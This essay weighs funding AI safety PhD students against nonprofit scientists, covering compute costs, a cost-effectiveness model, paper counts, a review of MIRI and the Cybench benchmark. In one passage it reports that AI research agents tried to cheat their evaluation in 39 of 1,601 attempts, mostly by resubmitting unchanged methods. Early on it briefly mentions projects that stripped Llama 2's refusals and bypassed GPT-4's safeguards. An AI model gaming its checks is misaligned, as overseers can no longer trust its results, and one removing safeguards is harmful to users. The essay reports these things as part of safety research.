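Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, which lets researchers retrain it or study its internals. This work can be cheap. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page lists a project that spent a few hundred dollars to make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. Another listed project found an automatic way to bypass GPT-4's safeguards. Two of its authors, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, are professors at Carnegie Mellon, so a university group could expose a weakness in a leading company's model without working inside the company.

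A researcher using a company's paid interface can send text to its model and get text back, but can't see the model's internal workings. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) puts the price of the strongest models in September 2026 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. At those prices, an experiment in which an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 on each, would cost $3,000. Repeating it under ten conditions would cost $30,000, about as much as the donor's part of a year's tuition at MIT. A professor with no cloud budget will run the experiment once, or on a weaker model.

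Safety researchers need inside access to AI companies less often than one might expect. Anthropic's fellows work on some of the company's own safety priorities but primarily use external infrastructure, such as open models and public interfaces, and more than 65 percent have published work from the fellowship. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models. According to the article, access also varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics.

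For the last row of the table, a nonprofit has no automatic advantage over a university lab, because it depends on a company's goodwill just as a professor does. METR has that goodwill because checking companies' models is its main business, but another nonprofit might not have it. A donor considering such a project should ask to see the access agreement before comparing institutions.

### Ways to fill the gaps

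The simplest remedy is a grant that covers research expenses but not salaries. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered such grants for model APIs, cloud computing and companies that collect data from people, and it expected to decide some of them faster than other grants. They work best when another source already pays the student. A four-A100 machine at 2024 prices costs $17,000 a year over five years, so a donor who would pay $98,000 a year for a student should prefer the machine if it raises the output of students already in the lab by more than about a sixth of one student's work. That seems likely in a group that queues for GPUs, but not in Aaronson's group of theorists.

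Donors can also fund a cluster that many labs share. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs one with 256 A100s and a support team, free to its users. By the end of 2024 it had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them in 2024, according to the center's *AISN #45* (2024). At under $200,000 for each eight-GPU machine, the hardware would cost at most $6.4 million, or about $17,000 for each of the 2024 papers if it lasted five years. Electricity and staff would add to this, and some of the papers would presumably have appeared anyway. Even so, at that price a shared cluster looks like a good purchase for a donor who supports many small labs. A donor who supports only one can't count on the existing cluster, because the center accepts new outside applicants only if they hold a safety grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

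Governments also offer free computing. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. The foundation's older program for sharing computers, ACCESS, has funding only until 2027. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users on these national systems between 2014 and 2023, so the programs have mostly helped institutions that already had more resources. *DOE Opens Free Supercomputer Access for AI Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy offers up to 10,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, enough to run a four-GPU project nonstop for more than a year. But the program is for AI in science, so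 a study of how models deceive people might not qualify.

University approval requirements can delay researchers' use of AI tools even when access is free. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that give academics model credits, accounts or computing. In eight or nine of them, the public terms didn't make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further approval from the university. Lavinda also described a firsthand case in which a US university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda, who had been awarded 25 accounts for a research team, asked for approval and after 18 days had received only an automatic ticket. One case can't show how common such delays are, but 18 days is a large part of a three-month project, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff can presumably settle the same question in an afternoon.

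Engineers are harder to supply than chips. Only 1.5 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues analyzed contributed tools or infrastructure, and a student who spends a year making everyone else's experiments run faster may have little to put in a thesis. A nonprofit can employ an engineer and assign that person to a professor's group, much as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative employs Stuart Russell's assistant. This costs about the same as hiring through the university, but hiring is faster and university pay scales don't apply. An engineer with an assumed salary of $150,000 costs $207,000 at a nonprofit with 20 percent benefits and 15 percent overhead, and $210,000 at MIT's benefit rate with 10 percent overhead. An engineer shared by four students adds about $52,000 to the cost of each, which is worth paying only if engineering limits their work.

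Other researchers have founded separate organizations. FAR.AI's founder, Adam Gleave, told Transformer that academic computer science is "not structured to support" the hardware and engineering teams that frontier training requires. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop AI that is safe by design. Bengio presented LawZero's nonprofit status as protection from commercial and government pressure, which is more a reason to stay out of a company than to leave a university. Donors may therefore be able to fund the same professor through either a university lab or a nonprofit. The lab suits students working on theory or small models, while the nonprofit suits a team of engineers with a large computing bill.

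### AI agents that do research

A university lab offers a donor many hours of junior work at a low price, but AI agents now do some of that work for far less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (harmful requests phrased to get past safeguards).

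For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain the model, wrote up the method before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. A separate program then scored the model on several safety tests and rejected the method if the model had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

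In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, and the humans closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, since the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents can make that many attempts because they are cheap to run, and their low cost is also why they matter to donors.

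An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, about half of what a donor pays to fund an MIT student for a week. The 150 training runs would take about 75 GPU-hours, plus time for scoring. A professor with four GPUs could repeat the study, though older chips would take longer. Proposing a method, running it and checking the result is also a large part of a student's work in an experimental group.

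The researchers still had to decide what to measure by picking the faults and assembling the tests. When the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The researchers also had to set up checks for cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Human advice on methods made no measurable difference. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

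Choosing which problem to work on is harder to automate. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for another human. Most models did little better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. The humans were also inconsistent, with only 53 percent agreement before they discussed the proposals with a colleague.

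So do agents weaken the case for students? They do if a grant mainly buys hands for routine experiments. They could strengthen it if what the students lacked was engineering skill, which agents can now supply. Five agents running all year would cost about $175,000, close to the fellowship computing budgets, and giving them to both a student and a METR researcher narrows the price gap from four to one to about two to one. How the student then compares depends on how much a student with agents achieves relative to a METR researcher with agents:

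| Student's yearly output relative to a METR researcher's, both with agents | Student's value per dollar relative to the researcher's |
|---|---|
| 0.3, because judgment is now what counts | 0.6 |
| 0.5, as in the imaginary grants | 1.0 |
| 0.8, because agents fill the gap in engineering | 1.6 |

Without agents, a student with half the researcher's output would offer twice the value per dollar. The evidence so far suggests that the bottom row applies to problems that already have good tests, and the top row to problems where someone must first work out what to test. No one seems to have measured either ratio directly.

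Small labs with an experienced professor probably gain the most from AI agents. Wen and colleagues, who ran an earlier study of automated researchers at Anthropic, write that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A professor with two students and a backlog of ideas could now try many more of them. Nonprofits also gain, but less, because they already employ engineers. This favors giving a strong existing group more money for computing and tokens rather than for more students, at least where the professor is already short of time to supervise.

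Agents don't solve the access problem, however. In another test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had an agent retrain an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. A university lab could afford the agent but would need Anthropic to supply the model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent on a behavioral safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

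## A model that prices a PhD student against a scientist

The budgets above show what each researcher costs, but a donor also has to judge how much a student's year is worth next to a scientist's. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) presents a model built for the Center for AI Safety, mainly to compare programs that draw young people into the field. For comparison, it also evaluates paying a research scientist for one year and paying a PhD student for five. In the model, funding the scientist was almost five times as cost-effective.

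No later model seems to repeat this comparison. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* measures viewing minutes per dollar. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, values a career in the field without distinguishing universities from nonprofits. However, its estimate of how much junior researchers produce would reverse the 2023 result.

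### The quality-adjusted research year

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist is at peak productivity and works today on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Anything else counts for more or less than one QARY, according to seven factors:

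| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scientist-equivalence (S) | Hours of a research scientist's work worth one hour of this person's, if the two are otherwise alike |
| Ability (A) | Hours of work at average ability worth one hour of this person's |
| Research labor (H) | Share of a full research year that the person works |
| Relevance (R) | Value of an hour on this topic, compared with an hour on adversarial robustness |
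| Productivity (P) | Output compared with the person's own career peak |
| Time discount (D) | Value of research done at time t, compared with research done now |
| Retention (K) | Probability that the person still works in AI |

The first two stay constant over a career and the other five can change, so the total for one person over 60 years is:

> **QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ H(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt**

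The benefit of a grant is this total with the grant minus the total without it. In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, so S is 0.02. They start research in two years, and the program moves them from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness. If every other factor is 1, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs by year 60. The ten yield 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

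### The two baselines

Both of the simpler grants pay for research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. The Center for AI Safety considers this topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. In the cost-effectiveness model, the scientist and the student would both work on something of no relevance without the money. Both are assumed to be ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher, and the benefits are assumed to stop when the funding does.

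| | Scientist | PhD student |
|---|---|---|
| Length of grant | 1 year | 5 years |
| Cost | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Scientist-equivalence | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ability | 10 | 10 |
| Gain in relevance | 10 | 10 |
| QARYs before productivity and delay | 100 | 50 |
| The same, per $1 million | 200 | 200 |
| QARYs in the full model | 84 | 8.7 |
| **The same, per $1 million** | **168 (published as 170)** | **35** |

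In the model, a student costs a tenth as much per year as a scientist and does work worth a tenth as much per hour, so the two grants would be equally cost-effective if not for differences in productivity and delay.

Delay accounts for the smaller part of the difference. In the model, research loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay, so work done after t years is worth 0.8ᵗ as much as work done now. That factor averages 0.90 over the scientist's single year and 0.60 over the student's five, a ratio of about 1.5. The published totals imply that the other factors average about 0.94 for the scientist and 0.29 for the student, a ratio of 3.2. Most of that gap comes from productivity, since students do their best work later in their careers.

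The 0.29 is lower than a co-author's explanation implies. When readers asked how one year of funding could produce 84 years of research, the co-author confirmed that ability multiplied by relevance was 100, and that delay and productivity reduced this to 84. In the same reply, the co-author put the student's productivity midway through a PhD at about half its peak and gave a rough total of 12.5 QARYs, which unspecified corrections reduced to about 8. If productivity were 0.5 throughout, the student grant would yield 15 QARYs, or 60 per $1 million, and the scientist grant would be 2.8 times as cost-effective instead of 4.8 times.

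### How much is a student's hour worth?

At the model's prices, the student grant matches the scientist grant if scientist-equivalence is about 0.48 instead of 0.1. The authors justify 0.1 by arguing that few PhD graduates become research scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times the citations of the average PhD at graduation. Neither argument is very strong. Citations accumulate over a career, so a tenfold difference in the total doesn't imply a tenfold difference in the value of an hour's work. Scientist jobs select largely for ability, which the model has already set at ten times the average for this student.

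The model multiplies the 0.1 by the low productivity figure, so an hour of the student's work counts for about 3 percent of an hour of a scientist's at peak productivity. The imaginary grants at the start put a student's year at half of a scientist's. The authors don't regard multiplying the two figures as double counting, because the 0.1 describes someone who is finishing a PhD and the productivity factor describes the years before that. But a donor who thinks the 0.1 already allows for inexperience should set the student's productivity to 1. The student grant then yields 121 QARYs per $1 million, and the scientist's grant yields only 1.4 times as much.

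*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* gives much higher figures for junior researchers: 0.30 of the field's average output in the first two years, 0.70 in the next two and 0.80 after that. The figures come from an older study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of the tenured faculty produced 15 percent of the output, or 0.30 of the average per person. If these figures replace both scientist-equivalence and productivity, the student grant yields about 150 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million, which is 3.6 times the figure for the scientist.

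That is a weak basis for a grant, because tenured Norwegian professors aren't PhD students and counting publications ignores their quality. The author has also admitted two errors in other inputs, including a forecast that doesn't exist, and warned that more of the numbers are probably wrong. But the 2023 model isn't much better supported, since its default values come from practitioner surveys and the judgment of the center's staff. The two models' estimates of the average value of a student's year differ almost twentyfold, and neither estimate comes from measuring it.

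The scientist's grant lasts one year and the student's lasts five, which also favors the scientist. One reader asked why the authors had chosen these lengths. If both grants last five years, the scientist's later work loses value too, and the scientist grant falls to 113 QARYs per $1 million, 3.2 times the student's figure. The break-even scientist-equivalence is then 0.32. About a third of the scientist's published lead therefore comes from the difference in grant length.

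### The model with real budgets

At the 2023 prices, a scientist costs ten times as much as a student. The actual budgets worked out earlier mostly give a smaller ratio, which makes the student less cost-effective relative to the scientist. The table below changes only the costs and keeps the model's QARYs, which are 84 for one year of a scientist and 8.7 for five years of a student.

| Student, cost per year | Scientist, cost per year | Student's QARYs per $1 million | Scientist's QARYs per $1 million | Break-even scientist-equivalence |
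|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, $50,000 | Model, $500,000 | 35 | 168 | 0.48 |
| Alabama at Birmingham, $55,647 | METR, middle of pay range, $544,410 | 31 | 154 | 0.49 |
| Alabama at Birmingham, $55,647 | METR, bottom of pay range, $394,680 | 31 | 213 | 0.68 |
| MIT, $97,713 | METR, middle of pay range, $544,410 | 18 | 154 | 0.87 |
| MIT, $97,713 | METR, bottom of pay range, $394,680 | 18 | 213 | 1.2 |
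| MIT with computing, $308,913 | METR with computing, $615,480 | 5.6 | 136 | 2.4 |

A break-even scientist-equivalence above 1 is possible because the model also multiplies by productivity. With a scientist-equivalence of 1.2 and productivity of 0.29, an hour of the MIT student's work would be worth about 35 percent of an hour from a scientist at peak productivity. A donor could reasonably believe that of a good student. On the Norwegian figures, the MIT student yields 307 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 213 for METR's cheapest hire. If courses and teaching take up a year and a half of the PhD, as supposed earlier, the student's figure falls to about 225, roughly level with METR's.

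In the last row, both researchers also receive the $16,000 of computing a month assumed earlier. This more than doubles the scientist's lead over the MIT student. If a student's hour is worth 3 percent of a scientist's, it makes little sense to spend $192,000 a year on GPUs for the student. However, the model has no factor for computing, so it can't show whether either of them would get more done with it.

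The nonprofit's figure depends on counting the new employee as a scientist. The model gives engineers a scientist-equivalence of 0.1, the same as students. METR advertised for a "member of technical staff" to carry out evaluations, who could be either a scientist or an engineer. Counted as an engineer and paid at the bottom of the range, that person would produce about 21 QARYs per $1 million, barely more than the MIT student. A weight of 0.1 seems too low for a field where experiments often have to wait for engineers, but a donor who raises it would also need to consider whether the student's weight is too low.

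Donors can get more QARYs per dollar from a PhD student by funding only the later years. If productivity climbs steadily during a PhD, three years of funding starting in the third year yield roughly as many QARYs as five years starting in the first, for three-fifths of the cost. The gain comes from funding better work sooner. It is smaller if the student had other support and would have done the same research anyway.

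### What delay costs

The authors based the 20 percent discount on how research topics grow. A new topic in machine learning often expands exponentially at first, so one more researcher matters far more in a field of three than in a field of 300. They guessed that if mechanistic interpretability had begun a year earlier, the field would have 20 percent more researchers. They also considered 30 percent plausible, especially for anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

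This reasoning applies better to new topics than to old ones. Donors have less reason to hurry once a topic has stopped growing quickly, so the rate should probably vary from grant to grant. Research may even be more useful if done later, because some safety work needs more advanced models or better concepts than exist today. The authors responded to this objection by arguing that current language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks and evaluations would remain useful even if the design of AI systems changed.

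The discount rate matters a lot for programs that produce research late. The model estimates that stipends for undergraduate research produce 18,000 QARYs per $1 million before it accounts for productivity, retention and delay, and 340 afterward. The rate matters less to the choice between a student and a scientist. With the other factors held at their implied averages, the scientist leads by a factor of 3.2 with no discount and 5.8 at 30 percent. The student would catch up only if research became about 50 percent more valuable each year.

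A year's delay in hiring reduces a grant's value by 20 percent, from 84 QARYs to 67 for the scientist and from 8.7 to 7.0 for the student. At the model's prices, replacing the lost work would cost $100,000 for the scientist and $50,000 for the student.

| Delay before work starts | Value lost at 10% a year | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days (waiting for a university's IT approval) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
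| 3 months (hiring a postdoc) | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 1 year | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 15 months (recruiting a new PhD student after a grant in May) | 12% | 24% | 36% |

By this calculation, a donor should pay up to 25 percent more for the same work if it can start a year earlier. This favors a nonprofit that hires all year, but the advantage is small compared with a fourfold difference in price. It disappears if the professor already has a suitable student, or if the nonprofit takes a year to find someone it wants. The calculation assumes that the donor's money goes unspent in the meantime. A donor who can spend it on something else until the student arrives loses less by waiting.

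Some people treat urgency as a deadline instead of a steady decline in the value of research. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* counts every year of a career in full until artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) arrives, and counts nothing after that. A deadline reduces the value of funding a student more than the value of funding a scientist. If AGI arrived three years from now, a PhD beginning today would lose more than half of its output, because the last two years are the most productive, while a one-year grant to a scientist would lose none.

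### The assumptions that could change the ranking

The authors call their inputs "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". People supplied many of the values after brief thought, and the authors then adjusted them to fit together. They offer the model as a starting point for discussion and say it can inform a decision but shouldn't settle it.

They tested how sensitive the results were to the inputs. One test widened or narrowed the gap in scientist-equivalence between scientists and everyone else by a factor of about three. Others changed labor costs, fixed costs and graduates' chances of getting a research job. The results for the field-building programs were mostly stable, and the largest shift came from the value of current PhD students. Applying the same threefold change to the student baseline gives 11 to 110 QARYs per $1 million. At the model's prices, funding a scientist remains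 more cost-effective throughout that range, though not by much at the upper end.

Relevance can change the result much more. According to the paper, switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a program's final impact a thousandfold. In the baseline comparison, the student is more cost-effective if the student's topic is at least 4.8 times as relevant as the scientist's, and the paper's examples include topics ten times as relevant as trojans. A student working on one of those would produce about 350 QARYs per $1 million, twice the scientist's figure. The scientist's lead also depends on the assumption that neither person would otherwise do anything useful. If the scientist would have worked on a topic with a relevance of 8 anyway, the lead disappears.

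A reader who had gone through the code questioned the tenfold ability factor. Every ability setting they could find was 1, and so was the average when they printed it out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, the public repository for the code, lists seven programs that the model evaluates. Neither baseline is among them, which may be why the figure was hard to find. The post compares the factor to assuming that a funder can reliably pick unusually productive people, but offers no evidence that funders can.

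Because the factor is the same for both people, it cancels out of the comparison. Setting it to 1 cuts both totals by 90 percent, and the scientist's total is still 4.8 times the student's. The factor affects the comparison if the donor is better at choosing one than the other. A scientist has a record of papers, while a new PhD student may have none, and the authors advise caution about rating the ability of people who aren't yet professional researchers. Elsewhere they give PhD students in a selective university safety group an ability of 1.5. With that value for the student and 10 for the scientist, the scientist's total is 32 times the student's.

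Differences between individuals could be even larger. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* guessed that impact varies by perhaps four or more orders of magnitude, even among very sharp people in the field. If that is even roughly right, a donor who knows one exceptional student should give little weight to the value of the average student.

### Supervision and the rest of the lab

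The student baseline leaves out the professor's time, which is strange because the model values an hour of a professor's work at ten hours of a scientist's, or a hundred of a student's. At the two hours a week assumed earlier, supervision is worth half a scientist-year per year, five times the 0.1 that the model assigns to a full-time student.

Suppose the professor is as able as the scientist and would otherwise have spent the supervision time on something irrelevant to safety. Then less than half an hour of supervision a week would make the student grant as good as the scientist grant at the model's prices. At MIT's and METR's costs, it would take about an hour and a quarter a week. The professor's time may therefore be the most valuable thing a student grant buys.

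Adding the student's work to the professor's may count some of it twice, because the weight of 10 may already reflect that professors direct other people's research. A professor who already works on safety would also take the supervision time from other safety research, and that loss should be subtracted from the grant's benefit. The calculation is most favorable when a grant brings a professor into the field along with the student. The model also leaves out managers at nonprofits.

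Both baselines also leave out everything after the funding ends, which matters much more for the student. In the model, a new PhD graduate is worth 0.67 of a scientist on average, nearly seven times as much as a student. If the grant is the reason a graduate spends the first year after the PhD working on trojans, that year could be worth up to 20 QARYs, more than all five years of the PhD.

Nothing in the model depends on the institution either. The scientist's employer isn't specified, and one reader could only guess that it was a lab. Apart from cost, a scientist at a university would score the same as one at METR. The model therefore compares a junior researcher with a senior one, and a university can employ both. It has no weight for postdocs, who may be the closest equivalent to a nonprofit's scientist that a professor can offer. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's minimum of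 $78,356 a year, a postdoc near peak productivity would need a scientist-equivalence of about 0.2 to match METR's cheapest new researcher, and one at 60 percent of peak would need about 0.3.

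## What each kind of institution has produced

The model's weights for students and scientists came from surveys and staff judgment. Records of what labs and nonprofits have produced would be a better guide, but a donor first has to decide what to count. Papers are the easiest to count. A donor could also count citations by other researchers, or adoption, which means that an AI company or a government uses a result in its own work. The donor ultimately wants progress on a problem, such as a more reliable way to catch an AI model deceiving its users, but nobody seems to publish a count of that.

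These measures can easily give different results, since a widely cited paper may change nothing at any AI company and a report that persuades one company to delay a release may never be cited.

### Counting papers

A public tracker launched in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. An AI model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then gave each safety paper one of 17 topics. The tracker separately searched the affiliations and acknowledgments in the full texts for safety organizations and funders.

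The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 percent of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), even though the 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS. Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5 percent. Four topics make up 73 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). The totals depend on how the classifier separates the classes. A paper about models that state falsehoods with confidence could plausibly go in either of the first two classes.

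MATS, the fellowship program, led the most safety papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The companies are ahead when every author's affiliation is counted, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

This result does not reliably show that a nonprofit narrowly outproduced a university. Mila is an academic research institute in Montreal whose members include university professors, but the classifier often credited it with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. It applied a stricter standard to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS gets credit for papers that mention it only in the acknowledgments, although the fellow may be a PhD student and the mentor may work at a company. Ordinary computer science departments hardly appear because the search used a list of safety organizations, and about three-quarters of the safety papers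 had no verified link to any organization or funder on that list.

The tracker also misses much of what nonprofits produce because it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. PhD students need accepted papers to get academic jobs, whereas METR can put a report on its website as soon as it is ready. The tracker includes only nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Control is Redwood Research's specialty, so conference papers are a poor way for a donor to judge Redwood.

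Universities play a much larger role in a broader count. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The tracker found 215 between 2019 and 2023. ETO defines safety more loosely, but most of the gap exists because ETO covers far more outlets, since safety made up about 2 percent of all AI research in its data and about 1 percent of the conference papers. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most articles, and Carnegie Mellon produced the most highly cited ones.

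Universities clearly lead in volume. This is expected, because Carnegie Mellon alone has many times more researchers than METR or Redwood, and ETO doesn't adjust for staff or spending. Citations don't settle the comparison either. Safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but that is a difference between subjects and holds for work from any institution.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

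Reading an institution's papers is a better way to judge its research than counting them, though it takes much longer. In 2016, Open Philanthropy commissioned an unusually thorough review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. MIRI had switched to full-time technical research in 2013 and had a budget of about $2 million a year.

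Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more new staff. MIRI sent three finished papers, a draft and an unpublished result. All five belonged to agent foundations, a program to describe mathematically how an ideal AI system would reason and make decisions. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The other was about how a system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

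Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also served as external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a full day.

They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its own program, and that the program had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one thought that few computer scientists could have written the paper on self-reasoning. The advisers agreed that the program was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which looks much closer to happening ten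 years later.

The advisers thought all the work reviewed was about what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They expected a supervised student to produce substantially more in the same time.

MIRI spent roughly $2.6 million over 18 months. One to three years of a student at MIT would cost a donor $98,000 to $293,000 even at 2026 prices so, taken literally, MIRI cost nine to 27 times as much for the same output. This comparison is unfair to MIRI because its budget also paid for other research, fundraising and operations, and the five results left out much of its senior researchers' work.

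In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to the student comparison. He knew Oxford's PhD students in mathematics and thought the most talented of them might match MIRI's output, but that the comparison's wording implied a much lower standard. MIRI was also trying to state new problems precisely, which is slower work for a student than filling in the details of an established field. Once someone has found the right definition, the proof may be easy, so a reviewer looking for difficult proofs could miss the contribution.

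Jacob Steinhardt, one of the technical advisers, replied that the reviewers had considered this. For example, one outside reviewer questioned why a paper's chosen properties were the right ones for a reasoner with limited computing power, and complained that the researchers didn't seem to consider what had motivated the problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had assessed MIRI's definitions as well as its proofs, but still gave MIRI more benefit of the doubt and donated to it.

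Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had expected a lukewarm reception. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reports that before the reviews, he gave one of the papers on logical uncertainty a 60 percent chance of a "meh" from outside reviewers and a 20 percent chance of a "good". His forecasts weren't all accurate, since he gave only a 10 percent chance of a "good" to the paper on self-reasoning, which impressed its outside reviewer most.

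Soares agreed that neither of two finished papers on logical uncertainty was very compelling alone. One described a way to assign probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The other described a way to learn from patterns. Given enough digits of pi, for example, it would assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being a 5 or a 3. The simplest versions of these methods conflicted, and attempts to combine them led to a more general method called logical induction, which was the unpublished fifth result. No outside reviewer had seen it, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

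### Two grants and a failed project

After the review, Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its reasons for the grant it recommended included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy expected to give strong academic groups similar amounts, but it didn't consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs.

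A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the amount it had earlier declined to give. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Dewey estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that a mature version of the program would significantly help people build aligned AI.

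In 2018, a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post complained that the larger grant depended on one anonymous reviewer and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the logical induction paper. Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The complaint has some merit because twelve people had reviewed MIRI's work for a grant less than a seventh as large. But the new reviewer had assessed MIRI's best result, which most of the twelve never saw.

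By then, MIRI had moved much of its effort to a different, mostly private project to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than deep learning. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". The 2017 grant was general support, so MIRI was free to spend it on this work. Most long shots fail, so this failure doesn't show that the grant was a mistake. But private research isn't included in a count of papers, and outsiders can't easily learn from it when it fails.

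MIRI is also a poor stand-in for today's nonprofits. It did unusual mathematics with little connection to mainstream machine learning, while METR runs experiments on current models. MIRI's case better illustrates how hard it is to judge research outside an established field. Expert reviews supported both a one-year grant of $500,000 and a three-year grant of $3.75 million, and few donors could afford even one such review. A donor to a university lab can at least see which of its papers passed peer review at a conference, although the reviewers weren't assessing the papers' value to the donor.

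### Results that companies and governments used

Adoption is a stricter test of research than publication, because an outside organization has to find the result worth its time. Outside organizations readily adopted *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry, Dulepet and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford team's test of how well AI agents can hack. It uses 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions and measures each task's difficulty objectively, by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The hardest took almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best model solved 17.5 percent of the tasks, and no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

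According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes have used Cybench to evaluate models. NIST, the US standards agency, later published its AI center's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 percent of the Cybench tasks, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,937,000 to Stanford for a benchmark of AI agents' hacking ability, led by Percy Liang. Liang also managed the Cybench project, and its team thanked Open Philanthropy for funding it. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024, a month before the Cybench paper came out. The grant probably paid for later work as well, so $2.9 million is best treated as an upper limit on what Cybench cost Open Philanthropy.

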